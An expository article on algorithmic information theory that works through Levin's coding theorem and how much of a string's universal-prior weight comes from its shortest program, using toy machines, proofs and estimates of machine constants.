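# How much of a string's weight in the universal prior comes from its shortest program

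## What are a string's weight and its shortest program?

The universal prior assigns probabilities to strings of 0s and 1s according to the computer programs that produce them. Strings with short programs get higher probabilities than strings with only long ones. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher seeking a general theory of prediction, set out the idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), where he acknowledged that he had few rigorous results. The mathematician Leonid Levin later supplied exact definitions and the basic theorems. The prior belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that generate it.

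If a fair coin decides each digit, a run of one hundred 1s has probability 2^(-100), about 10^(-30), the same as any other string of a hundred binary digits (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007, *Algorithmic probability*). Yet anyone who saw the run would suspect a simple mechanism behind it. Laplace had noticed this by about 1800 but had no way to quantify it. Solomonoff's idea was to use the coin flips to write a program instead of the string, and then run the program. For example, the eighteen-character Python program `print('1'*1000000)` prints a million 1s. At eight bits a character, the program is 144 bits long, so the chance of flipping it is 2^(-144), which is tiny but vastly greater than the 2^(-1,000,000) chance of flipping the million 1s directly.

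Many programs produce the same string. The string's weight in the universal prior is the sum of those programs' probabilities. The question is how much of that sum comes from the shortest program.

### Programs that mark their own end

An operating system records the length of each program file, but a stream of coin flips carries no such record, so the program itself has to show where it ends. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, calls a machine self-delimiting if it requests its input one bit at a time, with no end marker, and determines from the bits when to stop reading. If such a machine halts after reading 010, it never reads a fourth bit, so neither 0100 nor 0101 is a program. In general, no halting program is the beginning of another. A set of strings with this property is prefix-free, and a machine whose halting programs form such a set is a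 prefix machine.

Without the prefix-free condition, the probabilities of all programs can add up to infinity. There are 2^n strings of length n, and a program of length n has probability 2^(-n), so if every string were a program, each length would contribute a total of 1. The sum can be infinite even for a single output if the machine ignores surplus bits at the end of a working program. Adding k idle bits gives 2^k longer programs whose probabilities together equal that of the original, and this happens for every k. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) lists this divergence as "Solomonoff's problem" and removes it by admitting only prefix-free programs. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also warns that the standard proofs may fail if padded programs count as separate programs.

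An infinite sequence of coin flips, written as 0s and 1s after a binary point, is a number between 0 and 1. The sequences that begin with 010 fill the stretch from 1/4 to 3/8, whose length is 1/8, or 2^(-3). Two programs' stretches overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other. The condition on a prefix machine rules this out, so the lengths of the stretches add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality.

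Making a program self-delimiting takes a few extra bits. A program that copies out a string must also give the string's length, in a form that shows where the length ends. One method in Gács's notes is to put a 0 after every bit of the length except the last, which gets a 1. For a string of 100 bits, the length in binary is 1100100, which takes seven bits, or fourteen with the added markers. The copying program therefore needs 114 bits plus a fixed number for the instruction to copy. For a string of n bits, the shortest program has at most n + 2 log2 n bits plus a constant. Most strings have no program much shorter than that, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of n bits.

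### Universal machines and the weights they give

A prefix machine U is universal if it can imitate every other prefix machine. This means that for each prefix machine F there is a string g such that, for every string p, running U on g followed by p gives the same result as running F on p. The string g acts as a compiler for F.

It is not obvious that a universal prefix machine exists, because there is no general test for whether a given machine is self-delimiting. Gács constructs one by taking an ordinary universal machine and keeping a program's output only if no beginning or extension of that program has also finished by then. This filter leaves self-delimiting machines unchanged and makes the others self-delimiting, so a universal machine built from the filtered versions imitates every prefix machine and is itself a prefix machine.

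For a fixed U, the weight of a program is 2^(-length), with the length in bits. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, interprets this number as the probability that a random input begins with the program, because each coin flip must match the corresponding bit of the program and does so with probability one half. The combined weight of a finite string x, written m(x), is the sum of the weights of all programs that output x and halt. It equals the probability that U outputs x when coin flips supply its input.

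K(x), the prefix Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program for x. That program has weight 2^(-K(x)). The share of the shortest program is this weight divided by the combined weight:

share = 2^(-K(x)) / m(x)

If several programs tie for shortest, the share counts only one of them.

### A toy machine

A machine with only five halting programs is far from universal, but one can work out everything about it by hand.

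| Input | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | outputs x | 1/4 |
| 010 | outputs x | 1/8 |
| 011 | outputs y | 1/8 |
| 100 | outputs y | 1/8 |
| 101 | outputs y | 1/8 |
| 11 | never halts | 1/4 |

No input in the table is the beginning of another, and every sequence of coin flips begins with exactly one of these inputs. The string x has weight 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the string y has weight 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8, so random flips are equally likely to produce either.

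But their shortest programs differ in length, with K(x) = 2 and K(y) = 3. The program 00 contributes 1/4 to x's weight of 3/8, a share of 2/3, while each of y's programs contributes 1/8 to y's weight of 3/8, a share of 1/3. Someone who looked only at shortest programs would wrongly rate x twice as probable as y, when their weights are equal.

The same comparison can be made in bits. A weight of 3/8 corresponds to -log2(3/8), or about 1.415 bits, the length a single program would need to carry all of that weight. K(x) exceeds this length by 0.585 bits and K(y) by 1.585 bits. Each additional bit of excess halves the shortest program's share of the weight, so y's share is half of x's.

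The weights of x and y add up to 3/4. The missing quarter is the probability that the flips begin with 11, in which case the machine never outputs anything. An assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than one is called a semimeasure.

Suppose someone has the machine but no description of it, and runs all six inputs in parallel. When 00 halts, her estimate of m(x) rises from 0 to 1/4, and when 010 halts it rises to 3/8. That is the true value, but she can't be sure of it, because the input 11 is still running and would raise the total to 5/8 if it halted with output x. A quantity is lower semicomputable if one can compute estimates of it that only rise towards the true value, even if one never knows how close they are. Estimates of K(x) can only fall. If 010 halts before 00, the estimate starts at 3 and later drops to 2.

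A little study of the toy machine would be enough to show that 11 runs for ever. With a universal machine, no general method decides which programs halt, so m(x) cannot be computed exactly. The sum of m(x) over all strings is also strictly less than one. Gács proves that a lower semicomputable semimeasure whose total is exactly one would be computable, which m is not. Hutter and colleagues report that Levin showed m to be the largest of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, up to a constant factor, which is why it is called "universal".

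### What changes with the machine

All these numbers depend on the choice of U. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found independently, limits this dependence. Let V be a second universal prefix machine and g the compiler with which U imitates V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then g followed by p is a program for x on U, so K(x) on U is at most K(x) on V plus the length of g. The same argument, using a compiler with which V imitates U, gives the bound in the other direction. The two values of K(x) therefore differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

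The compiler g translates every program for x on V into a program for x on U, multiplying its weight by 2^(-length of g). Summing over these programs shows that m(x) on U is at least 2^(-length of g) times m(x) on V. Changing the machine therefore changes m by at most a constant factor. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, identifies this factor with the probability of guessing the compiler. The share is a ratio of two such quantities, so it can also change, by at most the product of their two factors.

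Chedid (2019) points out in *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* that the constant can be large. For a single string, the theorem guarantees very little. Take any string x, however irregular, and build a machine that outputs x if the first bit is 0 and otherwise runs U on the remaining bits. This machine is universal, and on it K(x) is 1, while K of any other string rises by at most one bit. Statements about K are therefore informative when they cover all strings, or an infinite family of increasingly long strings, for which a fixed constant becomes negligible relative to their length.

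### Why add up all the programs?

Solomonoff wanted to predict, which gave him a reason to count every program. In a 1964 passage that Chedid quotes, he wrote that assigning high probabilities to strings with many descriptions matches a feeling that "if an occurrence has many possible causes, then it is more likely." Later writers connect this with the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts. Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in a single object and to say what makes it random, and the shortest program was enough for that. His measure is closer to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. The universal prior combines both ideas, since every program for x adds to x's weight, and each additional bit of a program's length halves its contribution.

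A string's weight and the probability of its shortest program are equal up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. Popular accounts often add that the choice between them hardly matters. Schmidhuber's essay on whether a short program might be running the universe states the constant factor, then says that "the probability of a string is dominated by the probabilities of its shortest programs." Readers could easily take this to mean that one shortest program always supplies most of the weight. On the toy machine it supplies only a third of y's weight, and the constant factor allows much smaller shares.

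Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than the shortest weighs only 1/1,024 as much. But there are also 1,024 times as many strings of that length, and if enough of them were programs for x, they would together weigh as much as the shortest. Every string has infinitely many programs on a universal machine, if only because one can always insert a useless step, so the halving alone doesn't settle how much of x's weight comes from its shortest program.

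Grace Solomonoff, Ray's widow, illustrates the worry with a story in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*. Kolmogorov and Solomonoff sit on a porch, each with an immensely long string and a computer of the same design. Kolmogorov finds one program of 100 bits for his string. Solomonoff finds 2^50 programs for his, each of 110 bits. Kolmogorov's string is simpler when measured by its shortest program. But Solomonoff's string has about a trillion times as much combined weight, since his programs contribute 2^50 × 2^(-110) = 2^(-60) and Kolmogorov's single program contributes 2^(-100).

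In the story, one 110-bit program contributes at most 2^(-50) of its string's weight. By Levin's coding theorem, the shortest program's share is always at least 2^(-c), where the machine constant c depends on the machine and not on the string. According to *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026), this means that a string with many programs also has a short one. Solomonoff's 2^50 programs could be the string's shortest only on a machine where c is at least 50.

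## Why must one program carry a fixed share of the weight?

The coding theorem compares K(x), the length of x's shortest program, with the length a single program would need to carry all of x's weight. For every finite string x,

-log2 m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ -log2 m(x) + c

where c is the machine constant. The left-hand inequality takes one line to prove. The shortest program is one of the programs in the sum m(x), so its weight cannot exceed the sum. The right-hand inequality is the hard part. It is equivalent to 2^(-K(x)) ≥ 2^(-c) × m(x), and dividing by m(x) gives

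2^(-c) ≤ share of the shortest program ≤ 1

If c were 10, for example, the shortest program would supply at least 1/1,024 of the weight of every string.

On a machine that isn't universal, the shortest program's share can shrink towards zero. Suppose a prefix machine V reads a number n in self-delimiting form, reads n more bits, ignores them, and prints n ones. The string of n ones then has 2^n programs on V, all equally long, so each supplies 2^(-n) of the weight. For n = 1,000 that is about 10^(-301). A universal machine can simulate V, but it can also run a program that reads n and prints the ones without reading n more bits. This program is shorter by about n bits, so it has about as much weight as all 2^n of the others together.

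V's programs follow an obvious pattern, and anyone who noticed it could write the shorter program. The programs for an arbitrary string may have nothing in common except their output, but the theorem still applies to them because its proof uses only their total weight.

### Codes for known and unknown probabilities

Part of the argument is older than the universal prior. Vitányi (2013) recalls in *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity and universal probability* that information theory has matched probabilities with codes from its beginning. In a prefix-free code, a message of probability p can have a codeword of roughly -log2 p bits.

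This rests on the converse of Kraft's inequality. If the numbers 2^(-length) for a list of lengths add up to at most 1, then there is a prefix-free set of codewords with exactly those lengths. Gács proves this by sorting the lengths from shortest to longest and cutting stretches of size 2^(-length) in order from the left end of the interval between 0 and 1. The string that corresponds to each stretch becomes a codeword.

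If m(x) were computable, the coding theorem would follow almost at once. A fixed decoder could compute a code that gives each string x a codeword of about -log2 m(x) bits. The decoder followed by x's codeword would then be a program for x, with length about -log2 m(x) plus the length of the decoder. But an algorithm can only estimate m(x) from below, so it can't sort the strings by weight. A string that looks light now may gain weight later, when more of its programs halt.

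Vitányi attributes the solution to Levin's *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability* (1974), a paper mainly about how much information one object contains about another. The journal received it on 9 January 1974. In April, the Journal of the ACM received a manuscript from Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician at IBM who had reached the same theorem independently, and published it in July 1975. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits the self-delimiting measure K(x) to Levin, Gács and Chaitin.

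In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, Chaitin wanted program lengths to obey the laws of information theory without awkward error terms. The paper treats a computer as the decoder at the receiving end of a noiseless channel. Programs are the codewords, and their outputs are the decoded messages. Requiring programs to be self-delimiting was therefore natural, because it lets the receiver separate one message from the next.

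### Issuing codewords while the weights still rise

The proof starts by running all programs of U in parallel. Each round starts a few more programs and advances every earlier one by a step, so every halting program eventually finishes. Whenever a program halts with output x, the procedure adds that program's weight to a running estimate of m(x).

The procedure compares each estimate with the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. When the estimate for x first exceeds 2^(-k), the procedure gives x a new codeword of k+1 bits. If the estimate passes several thresholds at once, x gets a codeword only for the largest. Earlier codewords stay valid, so a string can have several.

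Suppose the five halting programs of the toy machine finish in this order:

| Program that halts | Output | New estimate | Largest threshold passed | New codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | x | 1/8 | 1/16 | 00000 |
| 011 | y | 1/8 | 1/16 | 00001 |
| 100 | y | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0001 |
| 00 | x | 3/8 | 1/4 | 001 |
| 101 | y | 3/8 | 1/4 | 010 |

The codewords are inputs for a separate decoder, so it doesn't matter that 010 is also a program for x on the toy machine. Both strings end up with a three-bit codeword, although their shortest programs differ in length, because the length of a string's last codeword depends only on the combined weight of its programs.

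**The codewords fit.** Let 2^(-k) be the largest threshold that the estimate for x ever passes. The string x has at most one codeword of each length k+1, k+2, k+3 and so on. The numbers 2^(-length) for these codewords therefore add up to at most

2^(-(k+1)) + 2^(-(k+2)) + 2^(-(k+3)) + ... = 2^(-k)

which is less than m(x). Over all strings, the total is less than the sum of m(x), and that sum is at most 1. The lengths therefore satisfy Kraft's inequality. In the table the codewords use up 3/8 of the available space, while the weights of x and y add up to 3/4. Codewords of k bits instead of k+1 would take twice as much space, which might be more than there is.

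**The procedure works whatever order the lengths arrive in.** Kraft's inequality guarantees enough space in total, but the procedure has to choose each codeword before the later lengths arrive, and a careless choice can waste space. Suppose it assigns 00 when it needs two bits and then 100 when it needs three. Five eighths of the interval is still free, but no one-bit codeword is left, because 0 is the beginning of 00 and 1 is the beginning of 100.

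We can avoid the problem by keeping a list of the free stretches and always using the smallest one that is large enough. If that stretch is too large, we halve it until a piece has the right size, and put the other pieces back on the list. After 00, this rule assigns 010 instead of 100, so the one-bit codeword 1 is still available.

Under this rule, no two free stretches ever have the same size. Cutting a stretch produces free pieces of different sizes, and if a free stretch of one of those sizes had already existed, the procedure would have used it instead. Suppose the procedure needs a stretch of size w and every free stretch is smaller. There are finitely many free stretches, and their sizes are different powers of two below w, so their total is less than w/2 + w/4 + w/8 + ... = w. But Kraft's inequality guarantees that at least w is free, so there must always be a free stretch of size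 w or larger.

Chaitin credits this argument to N. J. Pippenger. Shen (2023), in *The Kraft-Barmpalias-Lewis-Pye lemma revisited*, notes that the result is now often called the Kraft–Chaitin lemma. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) presents it as a problem of allocating computer memory, where each block must start at a suitable address. Gács and Vitányi cut stretches from left to right as needed, without the list of free stretches, and take the largest piece of each that corresponds to a codeword. This wastes some space, so the codewords are one or two bits longer.

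**A fixed decoder can turn a codeword back into its string.** The decoder reruns the procedure from the start until the procedure assigns that codeword to a string, then outputs the string. It doesn't need a stored list because the rerun always issues the same codewords in the same order.

The decoder must also find the end of its input without a marker. It reads another bit only when the bits read so far begin a longer codeword that the procedure has already issued. To decode 010 in the table, it reads 0, and then reads 1 because 00000, issued early, begins with 0. No codeword beginning with 01 appears until the last line, so the decoder waits. After that line it reads the final 0, matches 010 and outputs y.

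**The program is short enough.** The universal machine U can imitate the decoder with a compiler g. Let d be the length of g in bits. Then g followed by any codeword for x is a program for x on U. If 2^(-k) is again the largest threshold passed, m(x) is at most 2^(-(k-1)), so k is at most -log2 m(x) + 1. The codeword has k+1 bits, which gives

K(x) ≤ -log2 m(x) + 2 + d

The machine constant c can therefore be 2 + d. Neither number depends on x, since the same decoder serves every string.

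### What the indexing program does to a cluster

The indexing program for x is the compiler g followed by the last codeword for x. When run, it regenerates a list of outputs as they gain weight, and the codeword picks out one entry. The indexing program contains no part of any program in the cluster, so those programs may compute x in completely different ways. Each affects the codeword only by adding weight to x.

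The procedure runs the indexing programs, since they run on U, but its definition doesn't refer to them, so there is no circularity. When one of them halts, the procedure adds its weight to the estimate as it would for any other program. Together, the indexing programs for x supply less than a fraction 2^(-d) of x's weight, because the weights of the codewords for x add up to less than m(x) and the compiler multiplies each weight by 2^(-d).

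*A Geometric Coding Theorem* states that if k programs of length n output x, then x also has a program of length n - log2 k, plus a constant. The k programs have a combined weight of k × 2^(-n), and -log2 of this weight is n - log2 k. By the proof above, the constant is at most 2 + d.

Suppose 1,024 programs, each 110 bits long, output x. Together they weigh 2^10 × 2^(-110) = 2^(-100), as much as one 100-bit program. The indexing program is about 102 + d bits long, so it has about 302 bits if d is 200, almost three times the length of each of the 1,024 programs. The theorem still holds for this string, but the shortest program may be one of the 1,024, with a share of about 1/1,024.

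The indexing program is shorter than the programs in a cluster of k equally long programs only if log2 k is greater than d + 2. With d = 200, the cluster must have more than 2^202 members, or about 6 × 10^60. No cluster of 110-bit programs can be that large, because only 2^110 strings of that length exist. The table gives the lengths for several clusters with d = 200.

| Cluster | Combined weight | Length of the indexing program, at most |
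|---|---|---|
| 2^10 programs of 110 bits | 2^(-100) | 302 bits |
| 2^50 programs of 110 bits | 2^(-60) | 262 bits |
| 2^202 programs of 1,000 bits | 2^(-798) | 1,000 bits |
| 2^500 programs of 1,000 bits | 2^(-500) | 702 bits |

The second row is Solomonoff's string from the porch story. Its indexing program would be shorter than 110 bits only if d were less than 48. In the last row, the theorem does guarantee a program far shorter than any in the cluster.

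The guarantee matters most for families of strings whose clusters keep growing. If a family contains, for every even n, a string with 2^(n/2) programs of length n, the indexing program for each string has at most n/2 + 202 bits. This is less than n once n exceeds 404, and the gap grows with n. The value d = 200 is only illustrative, and on a machine with a smaller d the indexing program would become shorter than n bits at a smaller n. Chaitin uses the same inequality to limit clusters in general, showing that for any b, a string has at most 2^(b+c) programs that are no more than b bits longer than its shortest.

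The indexing program is impractical because it has to rerun an enormous number of other programs before it can output x. This doesn't affect K(x), which ignores running time.

### Other machines and other descriptions

The proof also works for weights that come from any other prefix machine F. Running F's programs and collecting their weights in the same way gives an indexing program on U for each of F's outputs. So if x has a large weight under F, it has a short program on U.

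Chaitin needed this more general form because his definition of universality requires only that every program on F have some counterpart on U with the same output and at most a fixed number of extra bits. Many programs for x on F could therefore share a single counterpart. The coding theorem shows that x still has at least a fixed fraction of its F weight on U, because the indexing program alone contributes that much.

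Programs that don't output x directly can also supply its weight. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* considers programs for symmetries, which are computable rearrangements of the set of all strings. A program counts towards x if its rearrangement leaves only x in place. Given x, a computer can build such a rearrangement by flipping the last bit of every other string, except that the empty string and the string that would have landed on x swap places. Given the rearrangement, a computer can recover x by searching for the string that stays in place. Each conversion adds only a fixed number of bits to a program, so the weights from symmetries agree with m(x) up to a constant factor, and the coding theorem carries over. The theorem therefore also holds for other ways of describing a string, provided that short programs can translate between the descriptions.

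### Why programs must mark their own end

The codewords in the proof exist only because the weights of U's programs add up to at most 1, which the prefix-free condition guarantees. The decoder must also be self-delimiting, since otherwise g followed by a codeword would not be a program on U.

Plain complexity, C(x), is the length of the shortest program for x on an ordinary universal machine, which receives its program with the end already marked. C(x) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, because an ordinary machine can also run self-delimiting programs. In the other direction, Gács shows that K(x) is at most C(x) + 2 log2 C(x) plus a constant. If C(x) replaces K(x) in the coding theorem, the error can therefore grow with the logarithm of the length instead of staying constant.

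A share calculated from plain complexity C(x) instead of K(x) can exceed 1, and it has no upper limit as strings grow longer. For most strings of n bits, C(x) is close to n, while K(x) is close to n + K(n), because a self-delimiting program must also encode the length. For most lengths near a million, K(n) is at least about 20 bits, ignoring constants, so 2^(-C(x)) is about a million times m(x) or more.

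### When a second string is already given

If the machine can also read a string y on an extra tape, K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For instance, a long text has a short program if y is the same text backwards. Whether the shortest program also carries a fixed share of the weight of x given y depends on how one defines that weight.

The theorem holds under the direct definition, which adds up 2^(-length) over all self-delimiting programs that output x when y is on the tape. According to Vitányi, several publications had relied on the conditional theorem although nobody had written out a complete proof. Vitányi's proof runs the codeword procedure separately for each y. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* also notes in its proof sketch, one decoder serves every y because it can read y from the tape, so the constant depends on neither x nor y.

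Classical probability theory instead defines conditional probability as the weight of the pair (x, y) divided by the combined weight of all pairs whose second member is y. Vitányi proves that no coding theorem holds for this ratio. For every length n, some string y of n bits produces a discrepancy of order log n.

For example, let x be K(y), written in binary. Since K(y) is the length of the shortest program for y, adding a fixed number of bits to that program gives one that outputs the pair (K(y), y). The pair therefore has about the same weight as y alone, and the ratio of the pair's weight to y's never falls below a fixed positive number.

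But a program that has only y on its tape still has to find K(y), and no general method computes K(y) from y. Chaitin reports a result of the logician Robert Solovay that, for the worst strings y of n bits, the shortest program that computes K(y) from y has close to log2 n bits. Such a program has a weight of roughly 1/n, which shrinks towards zero relative to the ratio as y gets longer.

Chaitin puts the shortest program for y on the tape instead of y itself. The machine can run that program to obtain y and count its bits to obtain K(y). With this change, the direct weight and the classical ratio agree up to a constant factor, and the shortest program that computes the output from this tape again supplies a fixed share of both.

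## How large is the share, and where does the rest of the weight lie?

The coding theorem sets a lower limit of 2^(-c) on the shortest program's share of a string's weight, where c depends on the universal machine but not on the string. For some machines the limit is one half, so the shortest program always weighs at least as much as all the others together, while for others it is 2^(-1000), and the theorem barely restricts the share for any particular string.

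### Machines with tiny shares

For any universal prefix machine U and number k, let U_k be the machine that reads k bits, ignores them and runs U on the rest of the input. U_k is still universal, because if g is a compiler that lets U imitate a machine F, then k zeros followed by g form a compiler for F on U_k.

Each program p for x on U corresponds to 2^k programs on U_k, because the ignored bits can have any values. Each of these is k bits longer than p, so together they weigh

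2^k × 2^(-(length of p + k)) = 2^(-length of p)

which is exactly the weight of p on U. The combined weight m(x) is therefore the same on both machines, for every string. But K(x) is k bits greater on U_k, so every share is 2^k times smaller. With k = 20, no string gets as much as a millionth of its weight from its shortest program. The machine constant of U_k is at least k, and k can be any number.

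No accepted definition of a "natural" universal machine rules out U_k. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar machine to show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a universal prior, can behave badly. The first m bits of each program scramble the agent's first m actions, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits, but they also describe the choice of universal machine as a big open question with no answer in sight. The total weight of all strings can't be used to rule out U_k either, because U and U_k halt with the same probability.

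It is just as easy to make the share large for a single chosen string. The machine that outputs x if the first bit is 0 and otherwise runs U on the remaining bits again serves as an example. The program 0 has weight 1/2, and all the other programs for x together have half of x's weight on U. If x has weight 2^(-1000) on U, then its shortest program, 0, contributes all but about one part in 10^301 of its weight on this machine.

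### Machines with shares close to 1

A small change to the proof of the coding theorem produces large shares for all strings at once. The decoder in that proof issues a new codeword for x whenever the estimate of m(x) passes another power of one half. If it instead waits until the estimate has grown by a factor of about 2^b, it uses only the thresholds 2^(-b), 2^(-2b), 2^(-3b) and so on, and issues codewords of b+1, 2b+1, 3b+1 bits and so on. These lengths still satisfy the Kraft inequality because they are a subset of the original ones.

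Now treat this decoder, D, as a machine in its own right, with the codewords as its programs. The programs for x on D differ in length by at least b bits. If the shortest has weight w, the next weighs at most w × 2^(-b), the one after that at most w × 2^(-2b), and so on. The combined weight is at most

w × (1 + 2^(-b) + 2^(-2b) + ...) = w / (1 - 2^(-b))

so the share of the shortest program is at least 1 - 2^(-b). For b = 1 this is a half, and for b = 10 it is 1,023/1,024.

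The shortest program for x on D can be up to b + 1 bits longer than -log2 m(x), where m(x) is the weight of x on U. Since K(x) on U is at least -log2 m(x), the shortest programs on D are at most b + 1 bits longer than the shortest ones on U. D is therefore optimal as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) define the term in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, meaning that no other machine's shortest programs are shorter than D's by more than a constant.

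But D is not universal, because no two of its programs for the same string have equal length. Some machines have two equally long programs for the same output, and a universal machine must reproduce both by putting the same compiler in front of each, which keeps their lengths equal. Bauwens and colleagues report an example by J. Miller of an optimal machine that is also not universal. Starting from a reference machine with complexity K(x), Miller builds a machine that has exactly one program for x of each length K(x)+1, K(x)+2 and so on. The weights of these programs add up to 2^(-K(x)), and the shortest program supplies half. On a universal machine, the combined weight of a string is never a power of two like this, because its binary digits are always random.

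We can still get large shares on a universal machine by combining D with U. Let W run D on the rest of the input if the first bit is 0, and run U on the rest if the input begins with 22 ones. W is universal because it can imitate any machine when given 22 ones followed by U's compiler for that machine. With b = 10, the shortest program for x weighs at least 2^(-11) × m(x) on D, and so at least 2^(-12) × m(x) on W, where it needs a leading 0. All of U's programs for x together contribute only 2^(-22) × m(x), at most 1/1,024 as much. The shortest program on W therefore supplies more than 99.8% of every string's weight.

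*Minimal programs are almost optimal* (Calude, Ishihara and Yamaguchi, 1999) proves a stronger coding theorem for a class of machines that need not be universal, and characterises all machines on which the theorem holds. *Characterization of Chaitin Machine Satisfying The Algorithmic Coding Theorem* (Amaya, 2001) works out several related constants. One of its results generalises the case b = 1 above. If no two programs for the same output have equal length, the shortest program always supplies at least half the weight.

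For any lower semicomputable semimeasure P, Amaya also builds a machine whose shortest program for each x has at most -log2 P(x) + 2 bits, or -log2 P(x) + 1 if P is computable. These shortest programs form a code that is "almost optimal" in the sense that its average length is within two bits of the theoretical minimum for P. One more bit is enough to make the machine universal.

These small constants are not values of c. A share compares a program's weight with the combined weight on the same machine, but if P is the weight m on some reference machine, the result compares program lengths on the new machine with weights on the old one. The new machine may have many other programs for x, which would raise x's combined weight and reduce the shortest program's share. W's shares are large only because we kept the contribution of U's programs small.

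### Why the share never reaches 1

A universal machine U can imitate the machine that ignores one bit and then runs U. There is therefore always a string g of s bits, with s at least 1, such that g followed by any program p gives the same output as p alone.

If we put g in front of every program for x, we get programs for x with a combined weight of 2^(-s) × m(x). The shortest program cannot be among them, because removing g would leave a shorter program with the same output. So the other programs supply at least 2^(-s) of the weight, and the shortest program's share is at most 1 - 2^(-s).

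On some real machines s is small. John Tromp, a computer scientist, designed binary lambda calculus to give program lengths a simple and exact definition. Lambda calculus is a notation in which every object is a function and computing means applying functions to one another. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp writes 01 for "apply the next function to the one after it" and 0010 for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Putting the six bits 010010 before a program therefore applies the identity to it, which has no effect on the output.

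With s = 6, the other programs supply at least 1/64 of every string's weight, and the shortest supplies at most 63/64, or 98.4%. The same limit applies to Keraia, a machine that Michael Stay presents in *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, because its six-bit string 111000 has the same effect. On W, a string with this effect must be long, since the other programs hold less than 0.2% of the weight.

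### What c might be on a real machine

The proof of the coding theorem gives c = d + 2, where d is the length of the compiler for the decoder. Finding d requires choosing a universal machine and writing the decoder for it. Leuenberger (2024), in *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, asked an online group on algorithmic information theory whether anyone had estimated the constant. The standard textbook proof gives a constant of 4 bits, but Leuenberger noted that this applies to a contrived machine and that the constant for a simple machine would be much larger.

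Nobody in the discussion could give a figure, but the lengths of other programs suggest a rough scale. The table lists several of these lengths, reported by Tromp, Leuenberger's correspondents, and Bauwens and colleagues.

| Program | Language | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Universal machine | binary lambda calculus | 232 |
| Universal machine for input in bytes | binary lambda calculus | 355 |
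| Universal machine | combinatory logic, a relative of lambda calculus | 425 |
| Interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | binary lambda calculus, byte version | 829 |
| Combining a program for x with one for y given x | binary lambda calculus | 657 |
| The same | combinatory logic | 1,876 |
| The same | Chaitin's version of LISP | 2,872 |
| Interpreter for Pascal on an early home computer | machine code | roughly 10,000 to 100,000 |

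The task in the fifth row is much simpler than the decoder's. The fifth-row program runs one program, passes that program to another and outputs the pair of results, while the decoder must rerun the whole procedure that issues the codewords. In reply to Leuenberger, Tromp judged that a program for the coding theorem in Chaitin's LISP would be far longer than 2,872 bits. For binary lambda calculus, d is therefore probably at least several hundred bits, and the example value d = 200 in the previous section was optimistic.

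A language can also be too simple for any constant to exist. Stay examines Iota, which has a single built-in function and writes every program as a tree of applications. When the program length increases by two bits, the number of valid Iota programs grows by a factor of slightly less than four. The shortfall accumulates, so the overhead for describing an arbitrary string grows with the string's length. Iota becomes universal once its programs can also read raw input bits.

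If c is 200, the guaranteed share is 2^(-200), or about 6 × 10^(-61), so the theorem allows the other programs for x to outweigh the shortest by a factor of 10^60. A string x is certain to weigh more than y if K(x) is smaller than K(y) by more than 200 bits, which is only 25 bytes, but for smaller differences the theorem allows either string to weigh more.

The same guarantee looks much stronger when stated in terms of length. If a string's shortest program has a million bits, then -log2 m(x) lies between 999,800 and 1,000,000, so K(x) differs from it by at most 0.02%.

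This difference explains why Kolmogorov tolerated larger constants than Levin did. In a passage that Bauwens and colleagues quote, Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and thought this good enough to define the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only tens of bits are tolerable in practice. He proposed a specific machine and thought one version of it might keep the differences to several tens of bits. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used it since. Their comparison with Pascal interpreters, which they call a rough analogy, suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

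The share has K(x) in an exponent, so Levin's stricter standard applies to it. An uncertainty of even 30 bits in K(x) would make the share uncertain by a factor of about a billion.

However, d + 2 is only an upper limit on c, and it comes from one way of finding a short program. Leuenberger suggested another method that might need less code. Roughly one string in 2^r has a description r bits shorter than itself. If 2^r programs of the same length output x and behave like randomly chosen strings, at least one of them should have such a description. A program for x could then unpack that description and run the result, without searching through all other programs.

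The argument gives an expectation, not a guarantee, because programs for the same string are not a random sample. Leuenberger later announced a full proof, with a constant about as large as the one for combining two programs, but did not post it in the discussion. Even with c = 657, the guaranteed share would be about 10^(-198).

For binary lambda calculus, the theorem and the self-imitation argument are consistent with a true minimum share anywhere from far below 10^(-60) up to 98.4%.

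### Counting the longer programs

The coding theorem also limits how many programs of each length can contribute to the rest of the weight. Let N_j be the number of programs for x with exactly K(x) + j bits. By Chaitin's limit on clusters, N_j is at most 2^(j+c), so there are at most 2^c shortest programs.

Every string has at least 2^k shortest programs on U_k, so c must be at least k, as before. Bauwens and colleagues note that each optimal machine has a fixed limit on how many shortest programs a string can have, and that this also holds for plain complexity.

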